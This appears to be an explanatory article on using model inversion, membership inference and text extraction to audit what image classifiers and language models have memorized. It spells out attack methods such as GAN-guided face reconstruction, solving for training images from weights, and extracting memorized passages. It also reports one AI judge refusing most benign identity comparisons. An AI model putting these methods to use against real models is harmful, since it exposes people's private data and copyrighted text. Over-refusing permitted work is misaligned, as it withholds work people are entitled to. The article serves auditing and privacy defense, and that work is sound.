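# Model inversion as a way to audit what an AI model has memorized

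## What an inversion audit tests

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the function and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. The developer can then release the model and keep the examples private. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image models, that developers who do this tend to assume the examples will not leak. Model inversion is one of several techniques that undermine this assumption. It works backwards from the finished model towards its training data.

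Security researchers devised these techniques as attacks. In an inversion audit, a developer, a regulator or an expert witness uses them to find out whether one particular model, the target model, holds particular material, such as a patient's record or a copyrighted novel. The answer can matter legally. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) point out in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that requests for erasure under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, presuppose that somebody can verify the removal. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing Times articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes.

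### Memorization

Every useful model learns from its data, and an audit looks for something narrower. Memorization here means information about a specific training item that the model encodes because the item was in its training data. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave the idea an exact form. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a training procedure A, a dataset S, and an item i in it that consists of an input xᵢ (say, a photograph) and its label yᵢ. The memorization score is

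mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h from A(S)] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for h from A(S without i)]

where h is the model that comes out of training. In words: the chance of a correct prediction on the item after training with it, minus the chance after training without it. These are probabilities because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data yield slightly different models.

Suppose someone trains 100 models on a collection of animal photographs that includes one picture of a hairless cat, and another 100 on the same collection without that picture. With the picture in the data, 95 of the models label it "cat". Without it, 15 do. The score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, and since Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5, the label counts as memorized. For an ordinary tabby, the figures might be 99 and 98, a score of 0.01. The models do slightly better on the tabby than on the hairless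 cat, but they would do almost as well without the tabby's picture in the data. The evidence of memorization is therefore the difference between the two rates, rather than accuracy alone.

Feldman's main result explains why good models memorize. Many real datasets have a long tail of rare types, some of which appear in the data only once. No learning procedure can tell from a single example whether it belongs to a rare type that will recur or is a one-off, so a procedure has to memorize both to reach the best accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested this on real networks, using an estimate of the score that avoids retraining for every item. The memorized examples included outliers and mislabeled pictures, but also unusual pictures that made the network more accurate on similar ones it had not seen. An auditor should therefore expect some memorization even in a carefully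 trained model, mostly of unusual items, which are often the ones people would least want leaked.

The score has two drawbacks as an audit tool. It requires many training runs, which an outside party can't feasibly do for a large commercial model. It also concerns labels, and a network can memorize that the hairless cat is a cat without storing anything like the picture. For language models, researchers use a related score called counterfactual memorization, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates. This score uses accuracy on a given text instead of whether a label is correct, and compares the average over models trained with the text to the average over models trained without it.

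Lawyers need a definition closer to copying. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) hold that a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They count as memorization the grainy but unmistakable copy of one training photograph that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces from the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". When asked for Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, ChatGPT produces a recognizable Vader in a scene that matches no training image. Cooper and Grimmelmann count this as generalization, but note that Vader's likeness may raise copyright questions of its own.

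### Four attacks and two kinds of access

Writers often use the names of these attacks loosely, so it helps to distinguish the attacks by what each one starts with and what it returns.

*Model inversion* starts with the model and a label, such as a person's name, and searches for an input that the model responds to as it would to its training data. The result is usually a composite. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the results as representatives of a class with content similar to the training images, and says the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

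*Reconstruction* is a stricter standard because it requires recovering an actual training item, exactly or nearly, by any method. *Extraction* is the version for generative models, in which the model outputs the item in response to a prompt.

*Membership inference*, unlike inversion, starts from a complete item and tests whether it was in the training data. One widely used form, which NIST describes, checks whether the model's error on the item falls below a threshold, because training lowers the error on training items.

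Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, a perfect membership test could solve the search if it were run on every possible image, but no test is perfect and there are far too many images to try. The two approaches also don't pick out the same people. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tabular data, found that membership and reconstruction scores disagreed for roughly a third of the records. An auditor therefore can't determine what an outsider could learn about a patient by showing that the patient's membership is hard to detect.

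The auditor's access to the model matters as much as the choice of attack. With white-box access, the auditor has the model's weights and internals. With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. An answer that contains only a label reveals little, while one that includes a confidence score, or a language model's probability for each token (a word or part of a word), reveals more. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) criticizes the auditing literature for using "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. It distinguishes instead between auditors who see the model's parameters throughout training and auditors who see only the final weights. An audit report can avoid the confusion by listing what the auditor saw.

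### From attack to audit

The term "model inversion" comes from a study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose proper dose depends partly on the patient's genes. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) took a model that predicts the dose from a patient's background and genetic markers, and showed how an attacker who knows the patient's dose and some demographic facts could use it to guess a genetic marker. The attack tries each possible value of the marker in the model, weights it by how common it is and by how close the predicted dose comes to the real one, and picks the value with the greatest weight. Its guesses were up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guesses from population frequencies alone.

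Most of that success had little to do with memorization. The attack also worked on patients whose data the model had never seen, because the model had learned a true relationship between genes and dose. The guesses were about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data, and only this difference suggests that the model retained information specific to those patients.

A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, reconstructed faces from recognition models they had trained on photographs of 40 people. For a given name, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence in that name. Online workers who saw a reconstruction from the simplest model alongside five photographs picked out the right person up to 87% of the time. These photographs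 came from outside the training set, so the experiment measured whether a reconstruction resembled the person, not whether it reproduced a particular training photograph. For the two more complex models, a reconstruction took about 21 and 11 minutes with access to the weights, but they estimated that it would take 50 to 80 days with queries alone.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) turned these demonstrations of harm into a measurement. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model completed the number. They then built a routine test in which developers plant made-up records, called canaries, in the training data, train as usual, and check how much likelier the model rates them than similar records that weren't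 planted. They applied the test to Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings to people writing email and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The paper's methods could not extract even a phrase planted 10,000 times, although the model rated it about 1,000 times likelier than a random alternative.

### How an auditor differs from an attacker

An attacker wants to learn a secret, whereas the auditor in *The Secret Sharer* had planted the secret and wanted to find out whether the model would output it. Che and colleagues build their threat model on this difference. The auditor may run exactly the attack that an outsider would run, but may use knowledge of the target only to score the outcome, not to shape the prompts or choose answers.

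The rule is easy to break by accident. In an extreme case, the auditor pastes the suspect passage into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tried this on the chat version of OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. It repeated passages from its training data and passages from elsewhere at the same rate, so even a perfect score on this test is not evidence that a model memorized the passage.

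An auditor who knows the target can also make measurements that an attacker cannot. With a copy of a novel, the auditor can compute the model's generation probability for the next passage, meaning the probability that the model produces that exact continuation after a given prompt, even when it is far too small for the passage ever to appear in practice. The auditor may also have the weights, and sometimes the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends assuming an adversary with at least as much power and information as a realistic one. This is sound advice for testing whether the model holds an item, but it can mislead when the question is what a stranger could extract. A hospital record that emerges only after the auditor types in its first half is in the model, but someone without the first half may have no way to reach it.

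### What a hit shows and what a miss shows

A valid recovery shows that the item is in the model, but a failed attempt shows only that this attack did not retrieve it with the access and effort used.

A recovery is valid only if the model does better on the item than on matched controls, which are items known to be absent from the training data but otherwise like it. The controls are needed because a model can also get items right from general patterns. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) had a health-record model predict the next part of patients' histories. Accuracy rose as the model received more of each history, both for patients in the training data and for patients outside it, and the gap between the groups never exceeded 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all the correct predictions reflected general medical patterns. One recovery that holds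 up against matched controls is enough to show memorization, however many other attacks fail.

Failed inversions, however many, do not prove that a model has not memorized an item. On Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized an item if any process can reconstruct it, including processes nobody has invented yet, so an auditor would have to rule out all of them. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own statistical test, which limits false alarms but does not estimate how much memorized text it misses.

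In an early example from 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues applied the warfarin attack to decision trees (models made of branching yes-or-no questions) built from lifestyle surveys. The attack did badly. On a question about watching pornographic videos, it would have wrongly concluded that the answer was yes almost 60% of the time. An auditor who stopped there might have judged the models safe. However, the hosting service also published how many survey respondents had followed each branch, and a new attack that used those counts inferred sensitive answers from two such trees with no false positives for people in the training data. The models were already leaking this information when the first attack failed. Auditors can still learn from a failed attack, for instance by planting canaries to check that the attack works, or by relying on differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits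 how much any one record can change the model.

Even if an audit reliably shows that a model has not memorized a particular document describing a hazardous procedure, the model may not be safe, because it could assemble the procedure from general knowledge. A developer's assurance that it has removed the document does not make the model safe either. Che and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had passed as "unlearned" produced the supposedly forgotten text again after a little further training on loosely related public data. Auditors can repeat that experiment only if they can train the model further, which normally requires having the weights.

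| Audit question | Attack | What the auditor starts from | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a face-recognition model hold this person's face? | Model inversion | The person's name or other label | White-box; black-box with confidence scores can work, often very slowly |
| Is this patient's record in the model? | Membership inference, plus reconstruction to see what an outsider could learn | The full record for membership; part of it for reconstruction | Black-box with confidence scores or probabilities |
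| Has a language model memorized this book? | Extraction | Passages of the book as prompts | Token probabilities, from the weights or from an interface that reveals them |
| Does the model hold this hazardous procedure? | Extraction, repeated after further training | Prompts that do not give away the steps | Black-box for a hosted service; white-box for downloadable weights or a claim of unlearning |

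## Reconstructing training data from a classifier

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A face-recognition classifier, for example, takes a photograph and returns a probability for each person in its training data. It cannot output a photograph, so an auditor who wants to see what it retained about someone has to use model inversion.

### Searching for an image

The simplest search adjusts an image pixel by pixel, as Fredrikson and colleagues did with faces in 2015. On its own, this often produces noise, because a classifier can assign a high probability to images that look like nothing to a person. In *SoK*, Wen and colleagues used the attack to make images that resemble random static, and a second classifier still assigned them to the intended classes with confidence above 0.9. Later attacks penalize unnatural images. DeepDream discourages abrupt changes between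 neighboring pixels, and DeepInversion also discourages images whose statistics differ from the averages that many networks store in their layers during training.

Most recent attacks search through an image generator instead of searching over pixels. The usual choice is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers w, the latent vector, into a realistic picture G(w). The attack then has four steps:

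1. Train a generator on public photographs of other people, or download one.
2. Choose a target person y and a random starting vector w.
3. Generate the picture G(w), pass it to the classifier, and read off the probability of y.
4. Adjust w to lower the loss below, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops falling.

The search looks for the vector w that minimizes

loss(w) = −log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w)

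The first term is large when the classifier assigns the target a low probability. It is about 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The second term uses public data to keep the search among plausible pictures, and λ sets its weight. Step 4 requires the classifier's weights, because the attacker must calculate how a small change in w would alter the probability. Someone with only query access can first train an imitation of the classifier on its outputs and attack the imitation, but Wen and colleagues found that the stronger attacks lose quality this way.

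The generator confines the search to realistic faces and fills in details that the classifier doesn't constrain. If the classifier's output depends on the eyes and jaw but hardly at all on the background, the search will determine the eyes and jaw, and the generator will add a plausible background from its own training. Both look equally sharp in the finished picture, so a viewer can't tell from the picture alone which details came from the target model.

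The result is usually a typical member of the class because the loss depends only on the probability of the class. Suppose the training data has 70 photographs of one woman, who wears glasses in five of them. A picture that captures what the 70 have in common can score at least as well as a copy of one of the five, and the loss does not steer the search towards the copy.

How much a typical picture of a class reveals depends on what the class is. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label-level privacy, which concerns what a class looks like, from sample-level privacy, which concerns a single training item. In face recognition, the class is a person, so a typical picture reveals someone's appearance. In a model that diagnoses diseases from scans, the class is a disease, and a typical picture reveals roughly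 what a textbook would. When Li and colleagues matched each reconstruction to the nearest training photograph, many photographs had no match, even under one of the strongest attacks. The nearest photograph may still look quite different from the reconstruction, so the attack probably recovered even fewer photographs than the matches suggest.

### Inflated attack accuracy

Researchers usually measure these attacks by attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a second classifier assigns to the intended person. They train this classifier, called the evaluation model, on the same private photographs but give it a different architecture, expecting that a picture that only exploits quirks of the target model will fail on it. Several recent attacks score above 90%.

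In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) re-scored 27 attack setups with Gemini 2.0, a model that accepts images as well as text. They showed it each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they showed the same person. The table gives their results for PPA (Plug & Play Attacks), which uses a powerful ready-made generator. The six target models were trained to recognize the 530 people in FaceScrub, a public collection of face photographs, and the generator was trained on faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

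| Target model | Attack accuracy (evaluation model) | Same person, according to Gemini | Share of Gemini's rejections that the evaluation model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.69% | 28.68% | 82.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.84% | 30.26% | 85.09% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 83.37% | 47.18% | 80.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.41% | 27.43% | 70.13% |
| MaxViT | 79.48% | 30.19% | 77.16% |

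For ResNet-18, the success rate falls from 91.39% when the evaluation model judges the reconstructions to 28.37% when Gemini does. The evaluation model barely distinguishes good reconstructions from bad ones, since it accepts 95% of the pictures that Gemini accepts and 90% of those that Gemini rejects.

The ranking of the models changes too. ResNet-18 looks the most exposed by attack accuracy, and MobileNet-V2 comes fourth. But Gemini recognized the target in almost half of the MobileNet-V2 reconstructions, compared with 27% to 30% for the other five models. The differences among those five are too small to rank them, since rewording the question moved Gemini's score by about three points.

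Attack accuracy exceeded Gemini's score in all 27 setups, by between under 4 and 71 percentage points. The gap was largest with a generator trained on 1,336 portraits in works of art. The evaluation model accepted 72.50% of its reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 1.56%.

Ho and colleagues explain the inflation by a link to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make mistakes a person would not make. In the kind that matters here, Type I, the input has changed so much that a person would no longer put it in the class, but the classifier still does. If T is the target model, x a real photograph of person y, x′ the reconstruction and f an ideal observer, then

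T(x′) = T(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A failed reconstruction that the target model still assigns to the intended class fits this definition. The search in step 4 is a standard way to make such inputs, since it raises the probability of a class by any means available. Adversarial examples often work on other models trained for the same task on similar data, so these may also work on the evaluation model, which was trained for the same task on the same photographs.

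To test this explanation, they gave the evaluation model reconstructions from ResNet-18 that did not show the target, and it assigned 89.04% of them to the target anyway. They also paired ordinary photographs of strangers with random targets, and the model assigned only 0.94% of these to the paired target. This comparison may overstate the role of adversarial features, because a failed reconstruction can still share a hairline or skin tone with the target, while a random stranger usually does not. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a closer control.

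The same problem affects claims about defenses. One defense trains only the later layers of a network on the private photographs. For a ResNet-101, it cut attack accuracy from 84.69% to 34.17% as measured by the evaluation model, but only from 28.68% to 25.09% as measured by Gemini. Most of the drop in the first measurement came from the evaluation model making fewer mistakes, and an attacker who adapted the attack to the defense might succeed more often.

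A multimodal judge can also refuse to answer. ChatGPT-5 refused for about 80% of pairs of real photographs that showed the same person. When Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity from the prompt, refusals fell to about 2% and the model answered 95% of these pairs correctly. An auditor who counted refusals as failed matches would have greatly underestimated how much the attack recovered.

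Gemini did not refuse to judge the reconstructions, but it accepted too many of them. Four people judged each of 300 reconstructions, and Ho and colleagues kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected. With real photographs of different people, it wrongly accepted only 4.41%. If the error rates from the 215 reconstructions held for the ResNet-18 attack, the true share of recognizable faces would be nearer 8% than 28%.

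That correction is rough because the 215 pictures came from ten different setups. A second comparison with human judgment gave false-positive rates of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the evaluation model. The evaluation model's rate is well below those in the table's last column, which treat Gemini's verdicts as correct. There is strong evidence that attack accuracy overstates leakage, but the size of the overstatement depends on the judge. An audit report should therefore name the judge and give its error rate on similar pictures.

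### Recovered data or filled-in detail

Much of the detail in a reconstructed face might come from the generator, even when everyone recognizes the person. Wen and colleagues examined this in a benchmark of ten attacks. They trained classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs of celebrities, and also ran tests on small pictures of objects and on handwritten digits. None of the attacks reproduced the training data exactly.

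They also estimated how much each classifier had memorized by averaging Feldman's score over 1,000 training items. The score fell as the training set grew, so one would expect the attacks to do worse on classifiers trained on larger sets. The table shows the results for Revealer, an attack that uses a GAN. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of two collections of images, and a lower value means they are more alike. For the last column, Wen and colleagues showed the multimodal model GPT-4o a training photograph with six reconstructions, one from each size of training set, and asked which was most similar. Random guessing would pick each size 16.7% of the time.

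| Training photographs | Average memorization score | FID for Revealer | How often GPT-4o chose this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 116.7 | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.981 | 103.4 | 18.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.862 | 94.9 | 19.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.539 | 94.0 | 13.7% |
| 15,000 | 0.386 | 93.8 | 9.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.301 | 93.0 | 5.3% |

As the model memorized less, the attack improved by FID but got worse by GPT-4o's choices. Two other GAN attacks showed the same conflict. FID measures how closely a collection of faces resembles the training set as a whole, and a classifier trained on more photographs better represents the whole set. An auditor interested in particular photographs should give more weight to GPT-4o's direct comparisons.

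Those comparisons support a link between memorization and reconstruction, but the number of photographs per person changed along with memorization, and either could account for part of the trend. The smallest training set seems to have contained one photograph of each of 1,000 people. If so, a typical picture of each class would be that one photograph, and the memorization score would have to be close to 1, since a classifier cannot learn to name someone without a photograph of that person. Wen and colleagues also picked out the reconstructions closest to the real photographs before GPT-4o saw them. An outsider could not do that, so the pictures show only the attacks' best results.

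Wen and colleagues compared classifiers trained from scratch on the target photographs with classifiers pretrained on other data and then trained further, or fine-tuned, on those photographs. GPT-4o chose the reconstructions from the fine-tuned models at least 97% of the time, for every size of training set. This suggests that fine-tuning a public model on a small private dataset, as many organizations do to build their classifiers, is riskier than training from scratch.

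To test whether the attacks recover the classifier's training data or the generator fills it in, Wen and colleagues trained the generator on a different collection of similar images. The quality of the GAN attacks fell moderately, and Wen and colleagues concluded that the attacks do more than fill in. This is weak evidence, because any generator of faces can fill in a face. The choice of training images for the generator appears to matter a good deal in Ho and colleagues' results. In one attack on a VGG16 classifier, Gemini recognized the target in 73.73% of reconstructions when the generator had learned from other people's photographs in the same celebrity collection, and in 48.47% when it had learned from Flickr images.

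Wen and colleagues ran two other tests of what the target model contributes. DeepInversion uses averages stored in the network's layers. When they prevented those averages from updating during training, DeepInversion's FID rose from 234.7 to 311.8 on the largest training set. The attack had therefore been using information from the training data, though only in aggregate. They also planted a black square in some training images, and several attacks failed to reproduce it.

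Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction*, offer a general way to draw the line. Suppose that every large collection of paintings includes the *Mona Lisa*. An attacker who "reconstructs" the *Mona Lisa* from a model has shown nothing, since the same guess would succeed without the model. Their test compares the real training set S with a fresh dataset T from the same source. A training method is safe against extraction if, for any attacker's output z,

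Pr[z matches S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z matches T] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. In words, the output must match the real data hardly more often than it matches data the model never saw. An auditor can apply the same comparison to a face, by checking whether the reconstruction resembles the person's training photographs more closely than new ones.

### Recovering individual records

Some attacks do aim at particular records. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered recognizable training images from the weights of small networks that sort pictures into two classes. They relied on a theorem about where training ends up. If a network of a suitable type already classifies every training item correctly and training continues, the weights approach, apart from their overall scale, a sum with one contribution from each item:

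θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for a training image and yᵢ for its label, +1 or −1. Φ is the network's output, and ∇Φ describes how that output responds to a small change in each weight. The number λᵢ is the strength of the image's contribution. It is zero for every image except those on the margin, the ones the network classifies correctly by the narrowest amount.

The attacker knows θ and solves for the images. The attack starts with at least twice as many random images as the training set contained, calculates the sum they would produce, and adjusts the images and the λ values to bring the sum closer to the real weights. Additional terms penalize negative λ values and impossible pixel values. Haim and colleagues offer the intuition that this should work because there are usually more equations than unknowns. Each weight supplies one equation, and their network had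 about 4 million weights, while 500 small color images have about 1.5 million pixel values to find.

From a network trained on 500 pictures of animals and vehicles, the attack produced noisy but clear versions of dozens of the actual pictures. Ordinary model inversion on the same kind of network produced blurry composites. The conditions, however, were favorable:

- The network was a simple one without convolutions, the layers that most image classifiers use, and its first-layer weights started close to zero.
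- Training ran for a million passes over the data, until the error had almost vanished.
- The training set was small, and the results got worse as it grew.
- Only images on the margin came back well.

The attack generated 100,000 candidates for 500 images, and Haim and colleagues identified the best by comparing them with the training set. An auditor who holds the training data can do this, but an outsider would have to guess which candidates matched training images. The method has not worked well on more typical networks. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, its reconstructions of celebrity faces scored below 0.05 on a measure of structural similarity where identical images score 1.

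Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) considered a much stronger attacker in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their informed adversary knows the weights, the training procedure and every training record except one, and tries to recover the missing record. For simple statistical models such as linear and logistic regression, the adversary can do this with arithmetic alone.

Consider a linear regression that predicts a medical measurement from age. At the best fit, the prediction errors of all the patients sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by each patient's age. Suppose the adversary adds up the known patients and gets 2 for the first sum and 90 for the second. The missing patient must contribute −2 and −90, so the patient's age is 90 ÷ 2 = 45. The error of −2 means that the prediction was 2 too low, so adding 2 to the model's prediction for age 45 gives the patient's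 measurement. The same calculation works with more variables, using one sum for each.

Balle and colleagues point out that the attack works whether or not the model overfits. It recovers the missing patient's record exactly even if that record had almost no effect on anyone's prediction, in which case a score like Feldman's would be near zero. A low memorization score therefore doesn't rule out reconstruction by someone who knows the rest of the data.

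Neural networks don't allow such a direct calculation, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing record. They first trained many versions of the target model, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. The second network learned from these versions to reconstruct the substitute image from a model's weights. They then applied it to the target model's weights.

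They counted a reconstruction as successful if it was closer to the target than the most similar image the adversary already had, because the adversary must then have learned something from the model. Across 1,000 handwritten digits, the average error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the most similar image. Across 1,000 small color pictures, it was 0.0049, compared with 0.0291. The target models had not overfitted much. Their accuracy on new images was within 1 percentage point of their accuracy on the training data for the digits, and within 5 points for the color pictures.

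The attack usually still worked when the model was changed, and it beat the baseline even when the adversary could see only the model's outputs. It failed when the adversary did not know the random weights that training started from, with errors rising to 0.0695 and 0.0931, far worse than the baseline. Keeping those weights secret protects many models trained from scratch, but a model fine-tuned from a public one starts from weights that anyone can download. Differential privacy also stopped the attack, even at settings too weak to hide whether a record was in the data.

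This attack requires knowing every training record but one, which few real attackers do. A developer auditing its own model has that knowledge and can use the attack to test the worst case for a given record. The test is limited to small models because it requires training so many copies.

### Whether the weights determine the data

Haim and colleagues left open why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed that only one set of images would fit the equations. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that there can be infinitely many such sets. They constructed false training sets from the real one by merging two images that have the same label and activate the same neurons into a weighted average, or by splitting one image into two, shifted from the original in opposite directions. The changes cancel out in the sum, so the false set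 fits the equations as well as the real one does.

The split images can sometimes be arbitrarily far from the original. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, a corner pixel may be black in every image. Once a network has reached the end point of the theorem, that pixel has no effect on the output, so a false training set can give the pixel any value. The same happens whenever the training images leave some direction in the space of possible images unused, which they always do when there are fewer images than pixel values, as in Haim and colleagues' experiments. Having more equations than unknowns does not prevent this, because many of the equations are redundant. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, but Haim and colleagues used networks with two.

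According to Refael and colleagues, the original attack worked because of prior knowledge. Haim and colleagues knew the range of valid pixel values, started the search at a suitable scale and penalized values outside the range. Refael and colleagues tested the attack without this knowledge. They trained a network on 500 artificial points at distance 1 from the origin and started the search at various other distances. All the runs fitted the equations about equally well, but those that started farther away ended farther from the real data. In a second experiment, they added a constant to every pixel of the training images without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the attack produced vague blends of several images, and with a shift of 5 it produced nothing recognizable.

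They suggest a secret shift of this kind as a defense, but concede that an attacker might work out the shift from the model itself. They also argue that longer training makes a network safer, because the false training sets can then lie farther from the true one. Haim and colleagues had found that longer training improved their reconstructions. The two results are compatible if the effect of longer training depends on the attacker's prior knowledge. Longer training makes the equations more accurate, which helps an attacker who can rule out impossible images, but it also allows a wider range of false solutions, which hinders an attacker who can't. An auditor nearly always knows what kind of data to expect and so can rule out impossible images.

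Kaplan and colleagues show that confirming a record was in the data can be much easier than reconstructing it. In their example, each record is a string of random bits, and a program publishes, for each successive pair of bits, only whether the two are equal. Someone who already has a record can check it against the published list and be almost certain that it was in the data. Someone without the record can't guess noticeably more than half of its bits, even with unlimited computing power. But if that person obtains a long list of candidate records that includes the real ones, they can use the published list to pick them out.

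## Extracting memorized text from a language model

Unlike a classifier, which only scores an image, a language model produces text, so an auditor can try to make it output a training text directly. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one to add. If the model has memorized a passage, it assigns very high probabilities to the passage's tokens.

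### The standard test

The most common test, discoverable extraction, splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each. The auditor enters the prefix and lets the model generate 50 more tokens by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The text counts as extracted only if all 50 match the suffix. Repeating the test on thousands of training texts gives an extraction rate. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this is the standard metric in research and in the reports that accompany new frontier models. The test works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it.

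Greedy decoding always gives the same output, so the test needs only one run per text, but that run can miss a passage that ordinary users would see often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the correct token was also the most likely. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the passage. Under random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so a user who kept submitting the prefix would get the passage about once in six tries.

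### Generation probability

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the generation probability p. For a suffix of tokens t₁ to t₅₀,

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁ … t₄₉)

The auditor doesn't have to generate anything to calculate this. It is enough to run the whole text through the model once and read off the probability of each correct token, which makes the measurement about as cheap as the standard test. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n independent tries is

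1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model gives 49 of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.93 each and the remaining one only 0.35, because it gives 0.60 to a different token. Then p = 0.93⁴⁹ × 0.35, or about 0.01. A greedy run picks the different token, so it fails every time. With random sampling, a single try has a 1% chance of success, 100 tries have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 tries have a 95% chance.

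A generation probability of 0.01 is very high for a text of this length, since it requires an average probability of about 0.91 per token. If the average were 0.3, p would be below 10⁻²⁶, and no realistic number of tries would produce the passage.

The value of p also depends on the sampling rule, so an audit report has to state the rule. Hayes and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most likely ones in proportion to their probabilities. To check the formula, they generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions.

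Pythia's training data included the Enron corpus, a public collection of the failed energy company's emails. The greedy test extracted 1.3% of a sample of 10,000 of these emails from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. With unlimited tries, the rate would reach 9.04%, but this ceiling counts any email with a nonzero chance of appearing, so it may include some that the model did not memorize. A more informative count includes only emails with at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries. That count covers 4.4% of the training emails, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection that the model had not seen. The auditor can use such unseen texts to decide how small a p still counts as memorization.

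The greedy test can also overstate what users see. On the same model, users would need more than 17 tries per email before the share of emails with an even chance of appearing exceeded the greedy rate. The test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues used probabilities instead, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries.

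An auditor who cannot see token probabilities has to estimate a passage's probability, p, by sampling. Detecting a passage with p = 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 samples, so checking thousands of such passages takes millions.

### Near-verbatim matches

Exact matching rejects a copy that differs by one comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts any continuation within five edits of the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of all the acceptable continuations. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1, the exact text had a probability of 0.143, and the total was at least 0.716.

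Calculating the total exactly is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token suffix by at most two replacements. Random sampling is slow too, since a reliable estimate of a total near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues use a form of beam search, which follows only the most promising continuations:

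1. Extend the prefix by each of the 40 likeliest next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
2. Extend each of those 20 by its own 40 likeliest next tokens, and again keep the 20 most probable.
3. Continue to the 50th token, and this time keep all the results, up to 800 of them.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

The sum is a lower bound because the search may have discarded some acceptable continuations. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 random samples. It works well for memorized text because a continuation with a total probability of at least 0.001 must stay close to the model's top choices at almost every step.

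The table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data each test extracted from the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter as many matches as the broadest test. The extra matches are unlikely to be coincidences, since match rates stayed near zero for 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended.

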